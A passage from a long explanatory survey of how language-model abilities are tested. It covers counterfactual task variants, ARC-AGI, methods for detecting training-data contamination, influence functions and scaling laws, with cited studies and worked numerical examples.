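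People might also make mistakes if they had to add in base 9 quickly. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people would manage with enough time.

### Ciphers with probable and improbable answers

A model's accuracy can also fall when the rule stays the same and only the answer becomes less probable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoning that a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in a task where probability should not matter.

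The main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift cipher that moves letters 13 places is called rot-13, and people on puzzle forums use it to hide spoilers. Moving every letter back 13 places decodes the text, whether or not the original makes sense.

The team took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling most of the words in the second. In the third set, the example became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13% when it was a shuffled one.

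Its mistakes leaned towards likelier text. In one message it turned the odd name "Annathon" into "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto p(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \; p(\text{answer})$$

Only one answer fits a given coded message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others, and the second factor should not matter. A network's estimates are rarely that sharp. Suppose that, on the letters alone, the network favours "Annathon" by 50 to 1, but that "Annabeth" is 200 times as common in text. The wrong name then wins by 4 to 1. If the network decoded more accurately and favoured "Annathon" by 10,000 to 1, the right name would win by 50 to 1. (These odds are invented, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model actually carries out this calculation.)

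The same study found that rare versions of a task were harder than common ones, much as Wu and colleagues had. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the team asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare form.

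GPT-4 may still have been capable of these tasks, since in most of the experiments the researchers simply asked for the answer, and they note that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy substantially. They claim only that some tasks and answers are harder for a language model than others that need the same procedure. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so the failures probably didn't happen because the model receives tokens rather than letters.

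### The repetition with o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than earlier models on the rare versions of tasks. For example, earlier models were much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1-preview scored 99.9% with second letters and 100% with first letters.

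o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on ordinary ones.

Scores close to 100% can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When o1-preview had to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, it did equally well with a shift of 13 and the rarer shift of 12 when the answers were highly probable, but worse with 12 when they were less probable. It also wrote far more tokens before answering on the rarer cipher and the rarer kind of acronym, even though its accuracy on the common and rare versions was nearly identical. The number of tokens hardly differed on the other three pairs of tasks.

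Training for reasoning made o1-preview much more accurate but didn't remove the effect of its pretraining. McCoy and colleagues suggest that adding a component that doesn't work with probabilities, such as one that runs Python code, might remove that effect.

### Letter strings and word problems

Running code was also central to a dispute about analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. GPT-3 did as well as university students, or better, on most of the problems, and the researchers concluded that it could reason by analogy without having been trained for the task.

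Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the letter problems with altered alphabets. For example, if b and u trade places, u follows a, and b follows t. If a u c changes to a u d, then r s t should change to r s b, but anyone relying on the ordinary alphabet will answer r s u. People did well with the altered alphabets, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than with the ordinary one.

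Webb and colleagues argued in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a reply, that the altered problems require counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, and that language models are bad at counting for reasons that have little to do with analogy. They found that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

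The disagreement is about whether working out the positions of letters in a new alphabet is part of the analogy or a separate task. The reply is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rule, since a program for the wrong rule would give wrong answers. But it doesn't fully defend the original claim, because GPT-3 succeeded with the ordinary alphabet without such help, and that success depended partly on knowing the alphabet extremely well.

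Altered school mathematics led to a more statistical argument. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 word problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from version to version. An irrelevant remark, for instance that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average, lowered scores much more. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that chance alone would cause much of the variation. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.8 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$ on a test of 100 problems, so scores anywhere between 72% and 88% would be unremarkable. This objection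 weakens the argument from variation, but it doesn't explain the effect of the irrelevant remarks. (GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, is a test for contamination.)

### Altered tasks and reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) provides the most direct later parallel to Wu and colleagues' result. It tested two small models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning. When the premises of a problem contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% in the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% in the smaller one. The researchers read the models' chains of thought and found that the models relied on what they had memorised instead of using the premise. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to violate common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7%. The tests differ,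 so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but training for reasoning clearly doesn't guarantee that a small model will accept an unfamiliar premise.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use "counterfactual" in a different sense, for questions about what would have happened. For example, a program adds a hidden number to its input and prints 10 when given 3, and the question is what it would have printed if given 5. To answer, one must first infer that the hidden number is 7, then run the program again to get 12. If the question states the hidden number, only the second step remains. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on coding questions that needed only the second step, but answered fewer than half of the full counterfactual questions correctly. Unlike switching to base 9, asking the full question adds work, so this result is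 stronger evidence of a missing skill than of difficulty with an unfamiliar rule.

Memory of familiar things can also cause errors when models interpret images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test in which models had to count the pieces in altered chess starting positions. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, all scored above 26%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 10%. Some of these errors may come from poor visual perception, since the same models also miscounted the rows and columns of ordinary boards.

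The number of attempts matters here, as it does in the dispute over reinforcement learning, because extra attempts help only with problems that a model sometimes gets right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of many addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10. They found that similar accuracy on the first attempt could accompany very different shares of problems solved at least once.

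### WhatIfBench

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 open questions about much larger changes to the world, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The team collected 611 candidates from discussion forums and sites for speculative questions, and kept these 220 after review. Just over half are about science and technology, and the rest are about history and society or combine the two areas.

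Such questions have no single correct answer, so the scoring looks at the explanation:

1. GPT-5.4 divides the answer into separate claims and draws the links between them, for instance from "no smartphones" to "slower growth of mobile internet".
2. It marks each causal link as supported or unsupported by the text of the answer. The share of supported links is the process score.
3. It rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and covers the important mechanisms. The average, as a percentage, is the rubric score.
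4. The final score is the average of the two.

Suppose an answer contains three causal links, two of them supported, and earns ratings of 7, 6 and 8. Its process score is 66.7, its rubric score is 70 and its final score is 68.3.

GPT-5.5 had the highest final score of the six models tested, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. GLM-5.1 had the lowest, at 51.99. Departing from the premise was a common fault in answers that scored below 60. It appeared in 14.5% of such answers from GPT-5.5 and in 30% to 39% of those from the other models. Missing causal links were more common in every model's low-scoring answers.

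A score of 64.62 is hard to interpret because the process score measures whether the answer's text supports its links, and a false but well-argued answer can score well. The judge and the top model also come from the same company. The team checked the final scores against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters, which is respectable for this kind of judgement.

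WhatIfBench has no matched questions about the real world. GPT-5.5 might score 65 on such questions too, which would mean that the altered premise hadn't lowered its score. The benchmark therefore can't show a drop like the one Wu and colleagues measured, only that the models' long explanations have gaps.

The 2023 finding partly holds for later models. Uncommon versions of a task were still harder for o1-preview in 2024, at least when the task was demanding enough to cause errors, and unfamiliar premises still caused large drops in small reasoning models in 2025. But the drops in other models may not be as large as GPT-4's. On several short tasks with a clear rule, o1-preview did almost as well on rare versions as on common ones. None of the later tests used Wu and colleagues' eleven pairs with the strongest models of 2026, so the gap in those models could be small or, on easy tasks, absent.

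### ARC-AGI

Other researchers have tried to invent tasks with no usual form. François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the best-known collection, now called ARC-AGI, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then a new input grid for which the solver must produce the output. Every puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from the examples. The rules draw on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialised knowledge shouldn't help.

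One of the public training puzzles has green lines on a black background, and in the outputs some of the black squares have turned yellow. In every example, yellow fills the areas that green completely encloses. A solver who had seen only one example might guess that yellow appears wherever black touches green, but other examples rule this out because they contain green shapes with a gap, and the squares inside those shapes stay black. The solver must then find the closed shapes in the test grid, including any that share a side, and colour the squares inside them yellow, without getting a single square wrong.

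According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so the format was familiar to the model, although the test puzzles had different rules.

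ARC Prize responded with harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, and the models of the time scored below 5%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games, all of which people can solve without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes.

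| Version | System | Date | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5 |
| 1 | o3 preview, lower computing | December 2024 | 75.7 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5 |
| 2 | Best models at release | March 2025 | below 5 |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7 |
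| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's features | September 2026 | 99.9 |

The figures for version 3 come from the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 publications *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Claude Opus 5* also gives that model's score on version 1. Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think's score, which ARC Prize had verified.

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with others. The higher score used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment. These features select which text to keep when a long game produces more than the model can easily use, and they account for the 37-point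 difference between the two scores. As with the scrambled alphabets, a model without such help can fail at a task even when it is able to work out the rules.

The jump from 0.50% to 62.7% took about six months and could mean that models had become much better at exploring unfamiliar situations. But once ARC Prize had published sample games, developers could also build similar ones for training, as they could with the grid puzzles. The hidden games would then be new instances of a kind of task the models had practised, so the score alone can't show whether the models had gained a more general ability to learn.

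## Searches of the training data

The most direct way to find out whether a model was trained on a test is to search its training data. Developers who publish benchmark scores usually search for the test questions themselves, because a model trained on a question and its answer may only be repeating the answer. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they have found ways to infer contamination from a model's behaviour.

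### Matching strings of text

Most searches look for long runs of text that a test question shares with the training data, since these rarely recur by accident. The GPT-3 team flagged a question if any 13 consecutive words in it also occurred in the pretraining text. They had meant to delete the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they scored GPT-3 again on only the unflagged questions. If memorised answers had raised the original score, the second score should be lower.

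In a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions, but removing them hardly changed most scores. The team put an asterisk on two results. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the search flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, had a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. On the Winograd pronoun test, the search flagged 45% of the questions, and the score fell by 2.6% without them.

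Many matches were harmless. In three reading-comprehension benchmarks, the search flagged over 90% of the questions because the passages came from web pages in the training text. In every case the team inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions and answers.

OpenAI used a quicker rule for GPT-4, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes. After removing spaces and symbols, the company picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and flagged the question if any of them occurred in the pretraining text. It concluded that contamination had "very little effect" on the exam results. GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of four exams, in per cent, were these:

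| Exam | Questions flagged | Score, flagged | Score, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 39 | 64.1 | 83.6 |
| GRE Quantitative (US graduate admission) | 35 | 71.4 | 88.5 |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 19 | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| AP English Literature | 82 | 75.6 | 60.0 |

GPT-4 did worse on the flagged questions in three of these exams, whereas memorisation would have made it do better. It did better on the flagged questions in English Literature, but that comparison includes only ten unflagged questions. OpenAI flagged 25% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and GPT-4's score fell only from 67.0% to 65.6% without them.

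The comparison assumes that flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard, which the GPT-3 team admitted they could not confirm. It also assumes that the search finds most of the copies, because any it misses raise the unflagged score and hide the effect. If the training text contains a fifth of a question's possible stretches, a search for three random ones will miss the copy about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). OpenAI also did not check the data it used for reinforcement learning.

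*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching internet-scale text, avoids the random picks. It checks the 50-character stretch that starts at each word of the question and calculates the share that occur in the text:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of stretches found in the text}}{\text{number of stretches checked}}$$

A question counts as clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty from 80%.

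Contamination can matter much more than it seems to have for GPT-4. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test of 450 logic questions, of which 175 shared a run of 13 words with the project's own training data. The questions and the matching training text came from the same collection, which the researchers had assumed was reserved for testing. Removing the 175 questions changed individual scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

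### Paraphrases and translations

A search for identical text misses a reworded question. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems. In the original, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", and in the paraphrase they "produce 16 eggs each day". The rest of the problem is reworded in the same way, so the two versions share no run of ten words. Anyone who has memorised the answer to one can still answer the other.

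The team had a language model reword test questions until the search no longer flagged them, then fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Fine-tuning it on MMLU questions translated into Chinese instead raised its MMLU score to 80.9%.

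This exposure was extreme, since the team trained its MMLU models on the reworded test 16 times. A single paraphrase on the web would have much less effect, but accidental paraphrases are common. Yang and colleagues built a detector that finds the training texts closest in meaning to a test question, then uses a strong language model to check whether any of them is the same problem. They found matches for 8% to 18% of HumanEval in widely used pretraining collections, and for 12.8% of it in CodeAlpaca, a fine-tuning set written by GPT-3.5. A developer who trains on such a set can contaminate a model without copying anything from the benchmark.

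Tests of the model's memory can also miss translated test questions. One method gives a model a benchmark question and checks whether it completes the original answer options word for word. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that models trained on translated test questions did worse at this than models that had not trained on the test at all.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a more rigorous test, which uses the order of a benchmark's questions. A model that was never trained on the benchmark file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, so the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random shuffles. The test detects only the file as published, so it misses paraphrases and questions that reached the training data one at a time.

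### Problems published after the training cutoff

Contamination is much less likely if a problem is newer than the training data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) used problems from Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and Project Euler, which sets mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Both websites had been publishing problems for years. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training cutoff for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

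In March 2023, Horace He reported an informal check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts and colleagues used thousands of problems to test whether GPT-4 did better on those that people had often copied to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, after allowing for each problem's difficulty rating. On Codeforces, each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of GitHub mentions multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 1.045 for problems from before its training cutoff and by 1.000 for later ones. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 1.025 and 1.014, and the second could be due to chance.

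If copies on GitHub helped GPT-4 only when they were old enough to be in its training data, then it had probably trained on them. The effect on Codeforces was small, however. Multiplying the odds by 1.045 raises a pass rate of 20% to only 20.7%. On Project Euler, the figure for GPT-4 before the cutoff was 1.478, and neither model solved any of the 73 puzzles published after it. (The newer puzzles might also differ in ways that the difficulty ratings miss, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledge.)

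*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) found a much smaller gap when it tested GPT-4 on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 exam, which was too recent to be in its training data, and 0.396 on the others, some of which were easier. Together these results suggest that GPT-4's programming scores came partly from familiar problems, but that it could also solve new ones.

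### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Waiting for new problems takes time, and their difficulty may change. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to match GSM8K as closely as possible. The writers worked without language models, and the team kept the problems private. If a model has memorised parts of GSM8K, it should do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

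Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k works only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They also showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the odd one out. The participants picked correctly 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another check, people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

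The models with the largest gap scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models had a gap at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families had smaller gaps. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had little or no gap, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k. For a model that solves 80% of such problems, luck could explain a difference of about 3 points between the two tests, but not a difference of 8.

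Models whose scores dropped more from GSM8K to GSM1k also tended to give the text of GSM8K's problems a higher probability, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which is some direct evidence of memorisation. But a model with such a drop can still solve problems it has not memorised. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved over half of GSM1k's problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with 25 times as many parameters.

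The strongest models may have had no gap because their developers removed test questions more carefully, or because a model that is good at arithmetic gains little from memorising a few answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to protect only its largest model from contamination.

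### Practice on the test task

A model with a small gap on GSM1k can solve new problems in the style of GSM8K, but it may have trained on many similar problems. OpenAI found copies of only about 1% of GSM8K's test questions in GPT-4's pretraining data, but it had trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's separate training set to improve its mathematics. *GPT-4 Technical Report* therefore places GPT-4's GSM8K score between a true few-shot result and one from a model tuned for the benchmark.

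Training a model on examples of a task is legitimate, unlike training it on the test questions, but its score then no longer measures performance on an unseen task. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) compared the results of twelve models, including several from the GPT-3 family, on datasets from before and after each model's training data was collected. The models did surprisingly better on the older datasets. On classification tasks whose examples could not have been in the training data, they rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Some of the difference between older and newer datasets may arise because the newer ones were harder, but it still casts doubt on the zero-shot and few-shot scores of that period.

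In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt estimated how much practice on the kind of task being tested contributes to progress between models. They compared more than fifty open models of up to 70 billion parameters. With equal training compute, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and well over 10 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice questions before testing it on MMLU, and on the same mathematical word problems before testing it on GSM8K.

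After this fine-tuning, the newer models no longer had a significant advantage. Differences in practice explained essentially all of the apparent improvement between the two generations at equal compute on these two benchmarks. They did not explain the improvement from more compute, which remained after the fine-tuning. The study didn't include GPT-4 or other closed models, since outsiders can't repeat the procedure on them.

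### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination and practice are hardest to avoid when a benchmark comes from public material. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in open-source Python software. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 with software engineers' help. Developers used the benchmark widely until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

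Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not ask for. The faulty problems, about 82 in total, made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of the hidden tests would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

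The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about what they remembered of each problem, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the description and the exact lines of the fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not require, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its chain of thought that the Django software had added this setting around version 4.1.

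A model with this knowledge can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so a higher score may come from better memory of the software's history rather than better programming. An experienced Django programmer might also know this, and using it would not be cheating. OpenAI does not estimate how many points memory added.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's problems are faulty as well. An automated review identified 200 of the 731 problems as faulty, and human reviewers identified 249. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have passed some of the faulty problems. Some faulty problems have tests that accept incomplete solutions, so passing them is no more reliable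 a sign of ability than failing the other faulty ones.

### How often terms and facts occur

Contamination checks search the training data for a particular question. Other researchers have counted how often parts of a question, such as its numbers, appear there. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) did this for arithmetic, using GPT-J and two smaller models whose pretraining text is public. It compared how often each number occurred in the text with the models' accuracy on problems containing that number. In some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth.

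A general procedure for multiplication would work equally well with 23 and 24, however often people write either number. Some common numbers, such as 10 and 50, are easier to multiply, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits GPT-4's later trouble with base 9 and suggests that these small models relied heavily on familiar combinations.

Language models answer factual questions much more accurately when many training documents are relevant to the question. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "Where was Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents,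 and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

Famous facts could be easier for some other reason, so the team also deleted the relevant documents for some of the questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the model had learned the facts from those documents.

### Influence functions

Training a model again for every question is far too expensive, and a count of documents doesn't reveal which ones affected an answer. Influence functions estimate what would have happened if one training document had counted for slightly more:

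1. Calculate how training on the document would push each of the model's parameters. This is the gradient of the loss on the document, $\nabla L(z)$.
2. Adjust the push for the rest of the training data, which holds some parameters firmly in place and leaves others free to move. The inverse of a table called the Hessian, $H^{-1}$, makes this adjustment.
3. Do the first calculation for the question and answer of interest, $\nabla L(q)$, and see how far the two pushes agree.

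The estimated influence of document $z$ on answer $q$ is

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive influence means the document made the answer more probable. Suppose a model has two parameters, the answer's gradient is (1, 1), and the rest of the data constrains the first parameter ten times as strongly as the second. A document with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of $2/10 = 0.2$, while one with the smaller gradient (0, 1) has an influence of 1.

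The full Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), used an approximation that made influence calculations possible for models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they scored about ten million training passages.

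For the smallest model, the most influential passages often just shared words with the question. For the largest, they were more often related in meaning, and English passages influenced its answers in other languages more than they influenced the smallest model's. But even the largest model sometimes generalised quite narrowly. Influence nearly vanished when a passage gave the key phrases in the opposite order. For example, if a model has to produce the name "George Washington", a passage that puts "the first President of the United States" before the name helps, but one that puts the name first hardly does.

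Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked, for instance, for the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer:

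| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code. Factual questions shared far fewer influential documents, since each depended on its own. The models therefore seem to have learned a procedure from many documents and applied it to new numbers, rather than looking up the answers.

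These are estimates from an approximation. The 5 million documents are also a small sample of the pretraining text, so an influential copy of an answer could lie outside them. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by experiment in *Programming by Backprop*, a follow-up co-written by Ruis. They fine-tuned models on the code of short functions, adding worked examples for some functions but not others. The models could then often work out what the functions without examples would return, even when the code was not in the prompt. For Qwen3-14B, one copy of a function's code was as effective as up to 100 worked examples.

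Besides the code, the models needed training on other functions to learn how code relates to results, and they were still less reliable than when the prompt contained the code. Even so, the result is causal evidence that a model can learn a procedure from a description, without any examples of that procedure in its fine-tuning.

### Tracing tools for open models

Influence functions still require a lot of computation, and newer tools are faster but provide weaker evidence. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches several trillion tokens within seconds and marks the parts of an answer that occur in them word for word. This can reveal that an answer was recited, but a match does not prove that the model used that document, and the tool misses sources that the model has reworded.

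The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) separates methods that infer the source of an answer afterwards, as OLMoTrace does, from those that prepare for tracing during training. *DebugLM* (2026) takes the second approach. It adds labels to the training data so that the model learns to report which dataset an answer draws on. In its tests, a conventional search for shared words never found the right dataset for WMDP, where the answers are very short. However, the labels can identify only a dataset, and a developer has to add them before training.

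### Which senses of "unseen" a search can establish

These methods are best at showing that a model has solved a new instance of a known task. A private test such as GSM1k, or a problem published after the training cutoff, is better evidence of this than a search for matching text, because a search can miss paraphrases. Publication dates can also show that a whole dataset is new to a model, if the developer reports the cutoff honestly and didn't add later material in fine-tuning.

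Outsiders can check whether developers kept a kind of task out of fine-tuning only if the model is fully open. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-4 shows only that the company did not keep school mathematics out of the training data.

No search can establish that a task is absent from all training text, partly because the task may be worded differently there. Ruis and colleagues' results also suggest that a model may learn to calculate slopes from code that contains no question about slopes. A search for such questions would miss that code, and anyone who did find it would have to decide whether training on a method counts as training on the task.

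## Comparisons of small and large models

Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same mixture of text, so a difference in training data can't explain why only the largest could reliably add three-digit numbers. Comparing models within a family therefore provides some evidence about the effect of size, even when nobody can show that a task was absent from training. Researchers have mostly used such comparisons to study whether the largest model's abilities could have been predicted from the smaller models alone.

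### Scaling laws

The loss is the easiest thing to foresee. As developers increase training compute, and with it the number of parameters and the amount of text, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form is

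$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the results of small models. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word.

For the GPT-3 family, Brown and colleagues fitted a simpler version without the constant, $L \approx 2.57\, C^{-0.048}$, with $C$ in units of $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Under this formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes almost two million times the compute. Because the loss falls slowly but regularly, a developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one.

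The curve doesn't reveal what the larger model will be able to do. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the probability that a model gives the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-\ell(y \mid x)}$$

where $\ell(y \mid x)$ is the loss on that answer. The scaling law predicts an average over all the pretraining text, and the loss on one kind of question can be far from the average. A fall in the average from 2.0 to 1.9 could mean slightly better guesses everywhere or the mastery of a few kinds of text. As Ganguli and colleagues pointed out, a model could learn arithmetic without any visible effect on the average.

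### Emergent abilities in 2022

Wei and colleagues, whose first author had also led the FLAN experiment, call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against training compute, an emergent ability stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it. Three of their cases were these:

| Test | Near chance | Above chance |
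|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | Smaller GPT-3 models | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
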